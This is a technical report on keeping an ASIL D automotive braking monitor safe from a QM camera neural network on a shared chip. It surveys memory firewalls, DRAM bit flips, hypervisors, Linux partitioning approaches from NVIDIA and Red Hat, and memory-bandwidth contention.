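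Documentation does not always settle such questions. In *XRDC init is causing a crash*, a support thread on NXP's website from late 2025, Bosch asked whether software on the S32G3's Cortex-A53 cores may change its own process ID at run time, which the chip's firewall can use to assign an access to a domain. The reply was that it may, and that a hardware lock should prevent two cores from making changes at the same time. Such a lock does not stop a core from setting the wrong ID. The reply added that the Cortex-M7 cores currently have no mechanism for checking the error status of the A53 cores. A forum reply is weak evidence about a chip's safety design, but a developer would need a firm answer to the same question.

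The safest arrangement is to have software with the same rating as the monitor set the rules during startup, then lock them until the next reset. NVIDIA's *Security Configuration* describes a setting that lets the processor write a firewall register early in startup but not later. If the rules can't be locked, ZVEI suggests comparing the registers regularly with their expected values, or rewriting them. The monitor could do this on every run, but the network might still have up to 10 ms to do damage before the monitor restored the rules.

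Developers also need to check what happens to memory that no rule mentions. On one family of programmable chips, if a developer puts a memory or device in a subsystem without naming an initiator, every initiator can reach it, according to Xilinx's *Zynq UltraScale+ Isolation Configuration*. Forgetting a line in the configuration then removes protection without causing an error.

### Silent software

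Another approach is to show that the network's software will never write outside its own memory. ZVEI calls such software "silent". It might, for example, check every array index and pointer before using it. Silent software has no safety function of its own, and the claim that it stays within its memory holds only under the conditions in its safety manual. If it also meets requirements on execution time and deadlocks, ZVEI calls it "implicitly safe".

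Some neural network software could qualify. A network with a fixed structure and image size does the same operations on every run, so a compiler can assign every buffer in advance. For a small network, the result may be a few thousand lines of code with no dynamic memory and no addresses that depend on the input. Engineers can review and test this code thoroughly, even though they cannot do the same for the network's outputs. A wrong weight produces a wrong path, but it does not change where in memory the program writes it.

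The camera network in the example is a much harder case. A bug in Linux, the GPU driver or the machine-learning framework could produce a bad address. Some operations also calculate addresses from the data, such as selecting the most likely objects from a long list. The GPU's own firmware would also have to avoid producing bad addresses.

If silence is the only thing that protects an ASIL D monitor, the developer also has to demonstrate it to ASIL D, so the software can no longer stay at QM. Hardware faults can also make correct software write to the wrong place, for example by flipping a bit in an address register, and the cores and accelerators that run the network are often not in lockstep. For a network of this size, silence is therefore best used to reduce the number of errors that the firewall has to stop.

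### Bit flips from permitted accesses

None of these checks prevents disturbance errors in DRAM. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. To read a cell, the chip opens its whole row. If it opens one row tens of thousands of times before the next refresh, or keeps the row open for too long, cells in nearby rows can lose or gain enough charge to flip their bits. The network can therefore corrupt the monitor's obstacle list in a neighbouring row while reading only its own memory, and an MMU or firewall won't block those reads because they are permitted.

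A normal camera network is unlikely to do this by accident. Caches absorb many of its repeated reads, and a network that runs every 50 ms spreads its memory traffic over many rows. But a stuck driver or a badly written GPU program could read the same few addresses continuously, and attackers do so deliberately.

Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoRD*, tested 212 DDR4 chips from the three major manufacturers to find how many times a row can be opened before a bit in a neighbouring row flips. Manufacturers do not publish this limit, and it changes over time. The lowest limit in a set of rows varied by at least 21%. A memory controller can refresh threatened rows early, but it may act too late if it relies on a single measurement of the limit.

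Error-correcting codes repair some of the remaining flips. They store extra bits with the data, and a simple code can repair one wrong bit in each group but not two. Olgun and colleagues modelled early refreshing, set from a single measurement, combined with a code that corrects one bit in 136. For the worst memory module, they predicted an uncorrectable error about every 14,000 hours. A car that covers 300,000 km at an average of 40 km/h runs for 7,500 hours, so this would be about one such error for every two cars.

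The predicted error rate fell to one in about 18 million hours when the system also checked and repaired all of its memory roughly every 65 hours and gave extra protection to any row that had flipped. One of ISO 26262's targets for ASIL D is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Olgun and colleagues used a deliberately harmful access pattern, many errors would miss the monitor's data, and cars often use other types of DRAM. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on a simple error-correcting code alone.

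The developer can also help protect the monitor's data by leaving unused rows between it and the network's data. This requires knowing which rows are physically adjacent, and rows with consecutive addresses may not be, because manufacturers rearrange them internally. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) describes a related effect that acts along columns, so a few empty rows may not be enough. Putting the monitor's data on separate DRAM chips avoids both problems.

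For a small monitor, it may be easier to keep the critical data out of DRAM. A list of 1,000 obstacles at 64 bytes each takes 64 KB, which fits easily in the on-chip memory of many automotive processors. That memory does not store bits as leaking charge, so the network cannot disturb it in this way, and the monitor also spends less time waiting for DRAM.

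## Hypervisors and operating systems as partition enforcers

Memory protection hardware relies on tables that software must fill in correctly. On a shared chip, this software is either a hypervisor or a single operating system such as Linux, and it usually also decides which program runs on which core. A fault in this software could remove every partition on the chip at once.

### What a hypervisor does

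Arm cores have a series of privilege levels. Applications run at the lowest, the operating system runs above them, the hypervisor above that, and secure firmware at the top. Martins and Pinto (2023), in *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems*, describe a typical start. Code in permanent memory loads a first bootloader, which sets up clocks and DRAM. A later bootloader then loads the hypervisor and, in most designs, its guests, which are the operating systems or simple programs it will host. The hypervisor then does the following:

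1. It assigns processor cores to each guest.
2. It fills in a second set of translation tables, so that each guest can reach only its own memory, and does the same for devices in the SMMU.
3. It gives devices to guests and routes their interrupts. An interrupt is a signal that makes a core pause and run a handler, such as the timer signal that starts the braking monitor every 10 ms.
4. It starts the guests.

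The hypervisor does less at run time. A guest runs directly on its core until it attempts a forbidden operation, such as reading memory outside its tables, and the core then switches to the hypervisor. On many Arm chips, the hypervisor also receives each device interrupt and passes it on. If two guests share a core, the hypervisor switches between them.

### A core for each guest, or several guests on one core

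Static partitioning gives each guest its own cores, memory and devices for as long as the system runs, so the hypervisor needs no scheduler. Bao, an open-source hypervisor, works this way. So does Jailhouse, which Siemens developed, but there Linux boots first and then installs the hypervisor underneath itself. That Linux also starts the other guests, and Martins and Pinto consider it arguably part of the software that every guest has to trust. This is a problem if the same Linux also runs the camera network. Jailhouse also seems to be dormant. Mignerey, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors*, found no commits since January 2023, whereas version 2.0.0 of Bao came out in March 2026.

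The disadvantage is idle hardware. The braking monitor needs 4 ms in every 10 ms when it runs alone, so its cores would do nothing 60% of the time.

Mignerey and colleagues also read the source code of schedulers that let guests share a core. The one in the hypervisor Xen follows a fixed timetable, as the avionics standard ARINC 653 prescribes. In their example, the timetable repeats every 10 ms and gives one guest a 2 ms slot. An interrupt that arrives just as the slot ends has to wait 8 ms for the next one. This delay is acceptable for a monitor that always runs at the same point in the cycle, but it may not be for a program that responds to unpredictable events.

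Xen's Credit scheduler divides CPU time by weight and wastes less of it. A guest that wakes to handle an event normally gets a temporary priority boost, regardless of how critical the guest is. If a new image wakes the Linux guest running the network just before the timer wakes the monitor, both are boosted, and the monitor must wait until Linux finishes or loses its boost. The scheduler removes boosts only on a 10 ms tick, so the monitor could miss a whole run.

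None of the ten scheduling methods in the survey has a setting for criticality, so the developer has to express an ASIL as a time slot, a budget or a priority. Most also don't check whether the processor can meet the guests' combined demands. For an ASIL D monitor, a dedicated core is much easier to justify, even though guests on separate cores still compete for memory.

### Why the enforcer needs the highest rating

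The hypervisor in the example car needs ASIL D, even though one of its guests is QM, because ISO 26262 requires an enforcer to have the highest ASIL of the components it protects. If a defect put a wrong entry in the translation tables, the network could overwrite the monitor's obstacle list and the MMU would permit it. Martins and Pinto give a broader version of the rule, in which everything a rated component depends on must have at least the same rating.

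The size of the code therefore matters, because developers need requirements, reviews and tests for all of it. The table gives Martins and Pinto's line counts and the average time an interrupt took to reach a guest on a 1.2 GHz Cortex-A53. Without a hypervisor, it took about 0.2 µs.

| Hypervisor | Lines of code | Interrupt delay, other cores quiet | Interrupt delay, other cores loading memory |
|---|---|---|---|
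| Bao | 8,400 | 0.84 µs | 7.3 µs |
| Jailhouse | 12,100, including its Linux driver | 1.1 µs | 7.7 µs |
| Xen | 67,300 | 2.8 µs | 23 µs |
| seL4 with its virtual machine monitor | 55,000 | 9.4 µs | 86 µs |

Even a small hypervisor needs the documents that an assessor would ask for, such as a requirements specification. None of the four came with them, although the Xen project had begun work on them. seL4 has a mathematical proof that its kernel does what its specification requires, but in 2023 the proof did not cover multicore configurations. Cesarano, Cotroneo and De Simone (2022) point out in *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* that safety standards set only high-level requirements for isolation, so the hypervisor's developer has to work out which mechanism satisfies which requirement.

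### Interrupts under load

The last column of the table shows interference between guests that never use each other's memory or cores. Martins and Pinto had a second guest write continuously to a buffer as large as the shared cache. This pushed the hypervisor's own code and data out of the cache, so it had to fetch them from DRAM before it could pass on an interrupt, and the delay grew seven- to ninefold. Reserving part of the cache for the monitor's guest reduced the delay, but Bao's delay returned almost to its unloaded level only when the hypervisor had a reserved part too.

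The braking monitor could tolerate these delays, since even 86 µs is less than 1% of its period, but these are averages and a safety argument needs an upper bound. If each interrupt held up the monitor's core for 86 µs, 70 of them in one period would use up its 6 ms of slack. At Bao's 7.3 µs, it would take more than 800. Fast control loops can tolerate less delay. In *Jiao* (2026), a paper on robots that mix critical and uncritical software, isolating a control loop that ran 1,000 times a second made its timing much more regular.

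Hypervisors can also deliver interrupts in the wrong order. When many interrupts arrived together, Xen and Bao delivered them to the guest in order of priority, but Jailhouse and seL4's virtual machine monitor delivered them in order of arrival. All four handled every waiting interrupt before the guest could start on the most urgent one.

Bao and Jailhouse can avoid most of this delay by letting the hardware deliver interrupts directly to the guest. The delay was then about 0.21 µs on a quiet chip and averaged at most 0.24 µs under load with a partitioned cache. However, this leaves the hypervisor largely unable to use interrupts itself, which makes shared devices hard to manage. The shorter delay is worth this limitation on a core that runs only a monitor.

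### What the guests still share

Even a static partitioning hypervisor leaves several things in common:

- Guests on Arm chips share one central interrupt distributor. The hypervisor has to check each guest's changes to it, or one guest could turn off another's interrupts.
- Xen and another hypervisor, ACRN, can run device drivers in one guest on behalf of the others. If the monitor gets its camera images through the network's Linux, a crash there cuts off the monitor's input.
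- The registers that control clocks, resets and power for several devices may lie in the same page of memory, and translation tables cannot divide a page. A guest with permission to reset its own device might then be able to reset the monitor's. The hypervisor can handle such requests itself, but it then needs more drivers and grows larger.
- All guests depend on the same boot firmware. On Martins and Pinto's board, a small real-time guest under Bao was running 1.7 seconds after power-on when it was the only guest, but needed 5.7 seconds when Linux started alongside it. Loading the guests' images took most of the time. The car has no monitor until this is finished.
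- All partitions come from one configuration. Jailhouse, for example, reads each guest's cores, memory regions and interrupts from a file that the developer writes, and a wrong address there could give two guests the same memory.

A fault in the hypervisor can also affect every guest. Cinque, De Simone and Marchetta (2022), in *Certify the Uncertified*, ran Linux and a small real-time system as separate guests under Jailhouse on a two-core board, and flipped random bits in processor registers as the hypervisor handled requests. In one set of one-minute tests, they injected these faults only while the hypervisor was handling the real-time guest. Most runs continued normally, but in about 30% the whole system crashed. In a few, partitioning worked as it should, and the hypervisor stopped the affected core while the other guest kept running.

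In a harsher set of tests, Jailhouse listed the real-time guest as running even though it was nonfunctional from the start. A developer therefore cannot use the hypervisor's status report as evidence that the monitor is running.

The experiment by Cinque and colleagues shows how a fault that starts with one guest can reach another through the hypervisor. The 30% figure is not a failure rate for cars, because they injected a fault every 100 calls and lockstep cores would detect many such bit flips. They also did not test for software defects.

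### VOSYSmonitor

An early design for ISO 26262 was meant to detect such faults while the car was running. *VOSYSmonitor, a TrustZone-based Hypervisor for ISO 26262 Mixed-critical System*, by Lucas, Chappuis and colleagues, describes a thin software layer that their company, Virtual Open Systems, developed to ASIL C. The layer runs at Arm's highest privilege level and uses TrustZone to keep the safety functions and their real-time operating system on the secure side of the chip and Linux on the non-secure side.

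Linux and the safety system can share a core, but the safety system has priority. Linux runs only when the safety system is idle, and an interrupt for the safety system preempts it. Switching between them takes 1.14 µs on a 1.5 GHz core. Linux therefore cannot starve the safety system of processor time, though it may get none itself while the safety system is busy.

VOSYSmonitor regularly tests its own protections. It checks that Linux still cannot access the safety system's memory and devices, compares a checksum of its own code with the original, and reads the registers that set the safety core's clock speed. These tests run on a different core and take 41 to 49 µs. If one fails, VOSYSmonitor can restart Linux away from the safety core, shut Linux down, or move the safety system to another core. With nothing else using the caches, shutting Linux down took 6 µs and moving the safety system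 took 19 µs.

The reaction is fast, but detection may be slow, because the developer can set the interval between tests anywhere from 1 ms to 10 seconds. At 100 km/h a car covers 278 metres in 10 seconds, so the longest setting would be useless for braking. At the shortest setting, the tests would take up 4% to 5% of one core's time, which seems acceptable.

The example car could not use VOSYSmonitor as the only barrier, because VOSYSmonitor's ASIL C rating is too low for the car's safety monitor. Higher-rated products exist, and Lucas and colleagues list Green Hills' INTEGRITY Multivisor as certified to ASIL D.

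### Safety software and QM software under one Linux kernel

Some companies want Linux to enforce the boundary between partitions instead of running inside one of them. Safety programs and QM programs would then share a single Linux kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. The companies are currently targeting ASIL B, so in the example car, the ASIL B lane-keeping program could share a kernel with the camera network, but the ASIL D braking monitor could not.

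Linux keeps ordinary programs apart quite well. The difficulty is the kernel itself, which includes the device drivers. Stoppa (2024), in *Interference Scenarios for an ARM64 Linux System*, explains that all kernel code uses the same map of memory, and that this map includes nearly all the memory belonging to programs, mostly as writable. Stoppa works at NVIDIA and wrote the document for ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on Linux in safety applications. One of its scenarios would look like this in the example car:

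1. The camera driver, which is QM, returns a page of memory to the kernel but, because of a bug, keeps the address.
2. The kernel gives the page to the lane-keeping program, which stores lane positions in it.
3. The driver writes to the old address. The kernel's map allows this, so the MMU does too.
4. The lane-keeping program steers by the corrupted positions.

An SMMU or memory firewall does not block the write, because the processor core making it is allowed to use that memory. Marking the page read-only for the lane-keeping program does not block it either, because the kernel reaches the page through a different page-table entry.

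Other faults can have the same result. The kernel's memory manager could allocate a page that is still in use, or a corrupted page table could make one page appear at two addresses. Kernel code can also overwrite the scheduler's records or the interrupt settings, so the lane-keeping program runs late or not at all.

Stoppa doubts that testing can rule out such interference. A buffer may overflow for years into a variable that no code reads. Then a new build puts something important at that address, and the old test results no longer apply.

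### NVIDIA's concept

Developing the Linux kernel to ASIL B would take about 1,200 engineer-years and cost roughly $300 million, according to an estimate NVIDIA (2025) gave at the Automotive Linux Summit in December 2025. Version 6.5 has nearly 37 million lines, of which a typical product uses 5% to 10%. The estimate takes 5%, or 1.8 million lines, and assumes that one engineer can qualify 1,500 lines a year. NVIDIA called these figures approximations, and it was arguing for an alternative, but they still give a useful sense of scale. At the same rate, Bao would take less than six engineer-years, though ASIL D work would probably be slower than ASIL B work. Linux also receives about 78,000 changes a year, so the qualified version would soon be out of date.

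NVIDIA's alternative divides the kernel internally. It gives each ASIL its own pool of memory and its own "context", a separate version of the kernel's memory map. Code in any context can read everything, but it can write only to data with the same rating or a lower one. In the example, the lane-keeping program's page would come from the ASIL B pool. The camera driver would run in the QM context, where that page is read-only, so the MMU would block the write in step 3.

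Threads have to change context as they work. For example, an ASIL B driver may call the kernel's ordinary function for printing log messages, which would have to be qualified if it ran with ASIL B permissions. *NVIDIA Linux For Safety* (Stoppa, 2026) describes a compiler plugin that adds a few instructions at the start and end of such functions. These instructions switch the thread to the QM context before the function runs and restore the old context afterwards. The memory manager can also stay at QM, because a small qualified monitor checks each piece of memory before a program receives it.

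Contexts don't guarantee that anything runs on time, so NVIDIA adds independent watchdogs for processes, threads and interrupt handling. In Stoppa's version, the chain ends in a hardware watchdog, which faulty software cannot corrupt.

The testing company TÜV SÜD reviewed the concept and reached the interim conclusion that it can "in principle" meet ASIL B. NVIDIA had not yet carried out a planned safety analysis that TÜV SÜD called key to showing that the monitors cover everything they need to. NVIDIA also still has to demonstrate that the protections are effective.

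Some progress came in 2026, when NVIDIA joined ELISA (2026) as a premier member in February and Stoppa presented the plugin and the chain of watchdogs at an ELISA workshop in June. But Stoppa described the features as demonstrators, not a product plan, and reported no results from the missing analysis. Even ELISA's approval would not settle the matter, because its working group on safety-critical Linux features studies how Linux could fail and does not certify systems.

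### Red Hat's containers

The software company Red Hat is further along with a different method. Its *Pioneering efficient automotive mixed-criticality software design* (2025) describes an operating system in which all QM programs run in a container, a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the machine. Only the devices and files that the developer has assigned to the container appear in it. The kernel also limits how much processor time and memory the container can use.

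To protect the kernel, Red Hat removes code that the car does not need, qualifies the parts that ASIL B programs use, and analyses the rest to show that it does not interfere. It also tests the system calls available to QM programs with many unusual inputs, using a kernel that detects memory errors, and measures how long safety programs are delayed while the QM side is under stress. An external ASIL B watchdog is the last safeguard.

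In a demonstration with the automotive software company Vector, running a program that generated heavy load among the safety programs slowed a driver-assistance application, but running it in the QM container did not. This is encouraging evidence about processor time, but the load generator was an ordinary program, so the demonstration did not test what a faulty device driver could do.

Red Hat announced certification of this mixed-criticality arrangement in January 2025, according to exida's *Red Hat Reaches Key Milestone in Push to Functional Safety Certification* (2025). In May, Murrali's *Red Hat Achieves Milestone With ASIL-B Certified In-Vehicle Operating System* (2025) reported that the operating system had earned ASIL B certification as a "safety element out of context", which means Red Hat developed it against assumed requirements and the carmaker must check that those assumptions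 hold in the actual car.

One of those conditions is that Red Hat's partners must certify to ASIL B or higher any driver that comes from outside the main Linux source or is loaded as a module. If the camera network's GPU driver is one of these, it cannot stay at QM. It could in NVIDIA's concept, because it would run in the QM context.

### Should Linux enforce the boundary?

Red Hat argues for a shared kernel mainly because it is more efficient. Safety and QM programs don't each need their own operating system, so the car starts faster and uses less memory, and developers can move resources between programs more easily. Red Hat still recommends virtual machines where a carmaker needs strong hardware-based isolation or has older software to keep. Avoiding a hypervisor probably saves little processor time, since Martins and Pinto measured a slowdown of less than 1% under Bao, Jailhouse and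 Xen when no other guest was creating load.

NVIDIA gives different reasons. Stoppa argues that a monitor outside Linux reacts more slowly, because each check requires a round trip, and that it cannot detect some failures inside the kernel's fastest code. A monitor inside the kernel can detect them, but it needs protection from the kernel. According to *NVIDIA Approach for Achieving ASIL B Qualified Linux* (Stoppa, 2025), NVIDIA also aims to avoid requiring Linux's maintainers to become safety experts.

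The two companies disagree most about analysis. Red Hat relies partly on analysing unqualified kernel code to show that it is harmless. Stoppa's ELISA document rejects such arguments unless they cover every possible interaction, and developers would have to repeat the analysis after each update. It adds that the kernel's mechanisms for limiting containers are themselves large and, by default, unqualified. A QM program that constantly opens files and starts threads makes the kernel run this code more often, so any bug in it has more chances to do damage. Red Hat can reply that it has qualified the kernel code its safety programs use, and that it has a certificate while NVIDIA has a concept. But the certificate covers a particular build and its conditions of use, and Stoppa's objection to relying on analysis seems right for a kernel that changes this quickly.

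Keeping Linux inside one partition avoids most of this dispute. A bug in the camera driver can destroy everything in that guest, but the hypervisor's tables still protect the others, and an update to Linux does not require revisiting the argument about memory. NVIDIA's own design keeps a safe hypervisor underneath Linux. For the ASIL D braking monitor, the better choice today is a separate guest on its own cores, or a separate real-time processor, isolated from Linux and the neural network. A shared kernel is more plausible for the ASIL B lane-keeping program, if the carmaker can meet the conditions for every driver the neural network needs.

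## Contention for caches, interconnect and memory bandwidth

A braking monitor with its own cores and its own protected memory can still reach the right decision after its deadline, even when its data is correct, because it shares the interconnect and DRAM with the neural network that processes camera images. The network's memory traffic can delay the monitor's fetches even if an MMU or firewall would allow every access.

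When it runs alone, the monitor computes for 1.6 ms and waits for memory for 2.4 ms. If other traffic multiplies the waiting time by s, one run takes

T = 1.6 + 2.4s milliseconds.

With no other traffic, s is 1 and T is 4 ms. At s = 2.25 a run takes 7 ms, and at s = 3.5 it takes the full 10 ms, so the monitor misses its deadline if s is any higher.

A safety argument needs the monitor's worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long a run can take on given hardware. If the chip runs nothing else, this bound depends only on the monitor's code and the hardware. On a shared chip, it also depends on the largest value s can reach, and therefore on what the other programs do.

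### Where the monitor waits

The last-level cache stores data in lines, typically of 64 bytes. Each address can go in only one small group of places, called a set, and when a set is full, a new line replaces an old one. A camera network that streams a 6 MB image and then its weights through the cache will keep replacing the monitor's lines with its own. The monitor's obstacle list is still correct in DRAM, but the monitor has to fetch it again. If a cache access takes 20 ns and a DRAM access takes 100 ns, each of these fetches takes five times as long as reading from the cache.

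Whether a GPU can do this depends on the chip. *Characterizing CPU-GPU Memory Sharing over Unified Memory Architecture* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Intel desktop chip whose cores and GPU share a 24 MB last-level cache, and a newer Intel chip whose GPU cannot use the cores' last-level cache. In NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, a computer module for robots and other machines, the cores and the GPU share a 4 MB cache directly in front of the DRAM. Even where the GPU cannot access the monitor's cache, the cores that run Linux and the drivers for the neural network may share it.

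A core usually requests one word or one cache line at a time over the interconnect, while an accelerator's DMA engine may request a burst of 256 words. Many interconnects let the initiators take turns, one request each, so one of the DMA engine's turns can last 256 times as long as one of the core's. *AXI-REALM* (Benz, Ottaviano et al., 2025) reports that, on an open-source chip design, such bursts raised a core's access time from 11 clock cycles to 266 and cut the speed at which it copied data to 1% of normal.

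Writes can cause another delay. Under AXI4, a widely used interconnect protocol, an initiator can request a write before its data is ready. Most interconnects then reserve the write channel for it, and the protocol sets no limit on how long the data may take to arrive. A DMA engine that copies from a slow device can therefore block other initiators while it waits for data.

DRAM consists of banks that can work in parallel, but each bank can have only one row open at a time. To serve a request for a different row, the bank has to close the current row and open the new one, so requests for different rows of one bank are served at least 45 to 65 ns apart. If several of the network's requests are waiting for the bank that the monitor needs, the monitor may have to wait for all of them. Memory controllers also tend to serve requests for an open row first and to send writes in large batches. Both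 practices improve average speed but can delay a single read by the monitor.

A small amount of memory traffic can cause a long delay. Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, ran a program that reads a large array on one core, with three "attackers" on other cores. On a Raspberry Pi 5, attackers that wrote to a single memory bank slowed the program 88-fold, though they wrote less than 440 MB/s, under 3% of the memory's peak rate. Attackers that spread their reads over every bank slowed the program least, even though they used the most bandwidth.

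At s = 88, one run of the braking monitor would take 213 ms. An ordinary camera network is unlikely to access one bank so persistently, and a Raspberry Pi is not a vehicle computer, although the same attackers caused the worst slowdowns on the Jetson AGX Orin. The result matters mainly because it shows that total traffic is a poor guide to delay, so a developer cannot work out s from the network's bandwidth use alone.

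### Robot tasks beside a language model

*RIPPLE* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports the most detailed recent measurements for a chip with a large GPU. The chip was NVIDIA's GB10, which powers a small desktop AI computer and has 20 Arm cores and a GPU sharing 128 GB of memory. The cores ran four typical robot jobs: mapping nearby obstacles, finding nearest neighbours among measured points, estimating distance from two cameras, and searching a store of past information. These jobs took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long while a language model generated text on the GPU. The same test caused no slowdown on a server whose GPU has separate memory.

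To find the cause, Zhang and Ma made a core follow a chain of addresses in memory, where each location holds the address of the next, so the core could have only one access in progress at a time. While the GPU was also generating memory traffic, the mean access time rose from 126.1 to 283.7 ns, a factor of 2.25. The share of accesses that missed the cache hardly changed, so evicted cache lines could not explain the delay. A calculation that used no memory ran at its normal speed, which ruled out a slower core clock. The delay therefore came from slower service at the DRAM.

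If the braking monitor's waiting time grew by the same factor, a run would take 7 ms, 3 ms under the deadline. But in another measurement on the same chip, a program that reads memory at 30 GB/s when running alone reached only 6.6 GB/s beside the language model. If the monitor's waiting time grew by that ratio, about 4.5, a run would take 12.5 ms and miss the deadline. So s may depend on the monitor's own code as well as the network's traffic, and a developer should not take it from someone else's benchmark.

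Giving the network less of the GPU barely helped. Zhang and Ma cut the number of GPU compute units available to the language model from 48 to 8, the lowest setting, and the robot jobs were still nearly as slow. Generating text mostly consists of reading weights from memory, and a few compute units are enough to keep the memory busy. Reducing the GPU's clock from 2.4 to 1.1 GHz shortened the jobs' median time by only 7% and halved the language model's speed. Contention between programs inside the GPU is a separate problem.

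### Byte budgets

Zhang and Ma's answer is Ripple, a scheduler that limits how many bytes the GPU may move while a CPU job is running. The GB10 does not report how much memory traffic each program causes. For a language model, though, Ripple can work this out in advance, because the model reads the same weights for every word fragment it generates. Qwen3-8B, one of the models in the tests, has 36 layers and reads about 0.39 GB for each. Ripple works as follows:

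1. From earlier jobs, it estimates how long each CPU task takes without interference and how much delay each gigabyte of GPU traffic adds.
2. When a new job starts, it subtracts the expected duration, plus a safety margin, from the time until the deadline. It divides what is left by the delay per gigabyte to get the job's allowance.
3. It releases this allowance gradually over the expected duration of the job, so the GPU cannot use it all at the start.
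4. It pauses the model between layers and permits only as many layers as fit the smallest remaining budget of any CPU job then running. It charges their bytes to all of those jobs, because the traffic delays all of them.

For example, suppose each gigabyte of GPU traffic delays the braking monitor by 3 ms. The monitor needs 4 ms to run and has a deadline of 10 ms, so it can be delayed by up to 6 ms. Without a safety margin, that allows 2 GB of GPU traffic, enough for five layers of Qwen3-8B.

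In one series of tests, Zhang and Ma set most deadlines at 1.5 times the 99th-percentile completion time on an otherwise idle GPU. Without control, the worst-affected task missed 99.7% of its deadlines. Under Ripple it missed 0.8%, and the language model still ran at 73% of its uncontrolled speed. In two one-hour runs, every task missed less than 1% of its deadlines.

### Why a 2% target is not a bound

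Ripple's target was for each task to miss at most 2% of its deadlines. That may be fine for a robot that can skip an occasional map update, but the braking monitor runs 360,000 times an hour, so 2% would allow 7,200 late results an hour.

The target also does not limit how late a result may be or how many late results may occur in a row. In 100 seconds the monitor runs 10,000 times, and 200 runs could be late. If those 200 were consecutive, the car would travel 56 metres at 100 km/h without a timely check. A worst-case execution time below 10 ms would rule out late runs, as long as the assumptions behind it hold.

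Zhang and Ma tested what happens when an assumption fails by having the GPU copy data at about 190 GB/s for three seconds, outside Ripple's control. Over the 100-second test, the three CPU tasks missed between 3.2% and 3.7% of their deadlines, so the runs did not meet the target. Ripple can limit only the work that it schedules. In the example car, a faulty camera driver could start a copy like this.

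Ripple's pauses also depend on code inside the software that runs the model. In the example car that software is QM, so the developer cannot rely on it to enforce a limit that protects the monitor. Zhang and Ma call their work a proof of concept for tasks that can tolerate some missed deadlines. Ripple could make interference rarer in a car, but something else would have to guarantee that the monitor meets its deadline.

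### Partitioning the cache

Two common methods give each program its own part of the cache, so the network cannot evict the monitor's data.

The first is cache colouring, which needs only software. The physical address of a page determines which cache sets its data can use, so an operating system or hypervisor can give the monitor and the network pages that map to different sets. *Multi-Objective Memory Bandwidth Regulation and Cache Partitioning for Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2025) describes cache colouring as widely adopted.

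Each cache set has several places for lines, called ways. In the second method, the hardware reserves some ways in every set for one program. *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025) tested both methods while another program used memory heavily. It notes that, by default, operating systems and hypervisors cannot access the registers that configure Arm's shared cache. A developer may therefore be unable to reserve ways at first, even on a chip that supports it.

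With partitioning, a monitor that could use the whole cache when it ran alone has only part of it, so it may need DRAM more often even when the network is idle. The developer therefore has to measure the 2.4 ms of waiting again with the partition in place. The hypervisor also needs part of the cache, as Martins and Pinto's interrupt tests showed.

Partitioning also does not remove all contention in the cache. The cache tracks the data it is waiting for in a limited number of slots. If the network's requests fill them, the monitor's next request cannot start, however the cache lines are divided. Sullivan and colleagues gave their simulated chip enough slots to avoid this, but a carmaker cannot change the number on a real chip. The monitor's requests to DRAM also still compete with the network's traffic there. On the GB10, where evictions explained almost none of the slowdown, a cache partition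 would have helped little.

### Budgets for memory traffic

The usual way to limit DRAM traffic goes back to MemGuard, which Heechul Yun and colleagues introduced in 2013. MemGuard gives each core a budget of memory accesses for a short, fixed period. A hardware counter in the core counts the accesses, and when the core has used up its budget, MemGuard pauses it until the next period begins. *LMS-AR* (2026) describes a later system of the same kind. According to the paper, both systems guarantee real-time tasks a share of the bandwidth, let less critical programs compete for the rest, and try to reuse bandwidth that a program has reserved but does not need.

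MemGuard would not be enough for the example car. It counts memory traffic from CPU cores, and pausing the core that started a GPU job does not stop the GPU from reading memory. MemGuard is also a Linux kernel module, so it would need the monitor's ASIL D rating while running inside a kernel that has no ASIL rating. A hypervisor rated ASIL D could limit the cores' traffic in the same way, but the GPU would still need a separate limit.

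Choosing a budget is also hard. If a developer does not know which banks the network will use, the safe assumption is that all its requests go to different rows of one bank. Sullivan and colleagues calculate how much data the memory can deliver in this case, which they call the guaranteed bandwidth, by dividing 64 bytes by the minimum time between opening two rows. For the Jetson AGX Orin, with an estimated 60 ns between rows, this gives 1,067 MB/s, and they measured 1,042 MB/s. The memory's peak rate is 204.8 GB/s, almost 200 times as much.

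Newer memory does not help much, because manufacturers have raised the peak rate mainly by adding banks and faster connections, while the time to open a row has stayed about the same.

Sullivan and colleagues then looked for a bandwidth budget that would protect a real-time program on a simulated four-core chip. To keep the slowdown to about 10% against the worst attackers, they had to limit the other three cores to 53 MB/s in total. The camera network in the example car receives a 6 MB image every 50 ms, which is 120 MB/s, not counting the network's weights.

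They solve this by counting the accesses to each bank separately. A program that spreads its requests over eight banks can then use nearly eight times as much bandwidth, while an attack on one bank meets the same limit as before. Ordinary programs ran 5.74 times faster on average than under a single limit. However, when the attackers wrote to all banks, the slowdown was 13% instead of 3%. The regulator would enlarge the chip by less than 0.5% and lower its maximum clock speed by 3%.

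This design is promising, but it exists only in simulation. It also sits in the cache that the cores share, so GPU traffic would bypass it on chips where the GPU reaches the DRAM by a different path.

### Arm's MPAM

Arm's own scheme is Memory System Resource Partitioning and Monitoring (MPAM). Each memory request carries a number identifying its partition, and the hardware that handles the request can use that number to apply limits. Arm lists caches, interconnect bandwidth and memory bandwidth among the resources that MPAM can divide, and says the method varies by resource. The hardware can also measure how much each partition uses. Devices can label their requests too, so in principle MPAM can cover a GPU as well as the CPU cores.

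MPAM has been slow to arrive. In May 2025, *Multi-Objective Memory Bandwidth Regulation and Cache Partitioning for Multicore Real-Time Systems* found no off-the-shelf hardware with it. A basic driver entered Linux 6.19, according to the kernel's *History log of /linux/drivers/resctrl/mpam_devices.c*. In July 2026, control of bandwidth at the memory itself was still a proposal for Linux, in the patch set *[PATCH RFC 00/23] resctrl*. On the GB10, Zhang and Ma found that the kernel had an MPAM driver but the firmware did not enable the feature.

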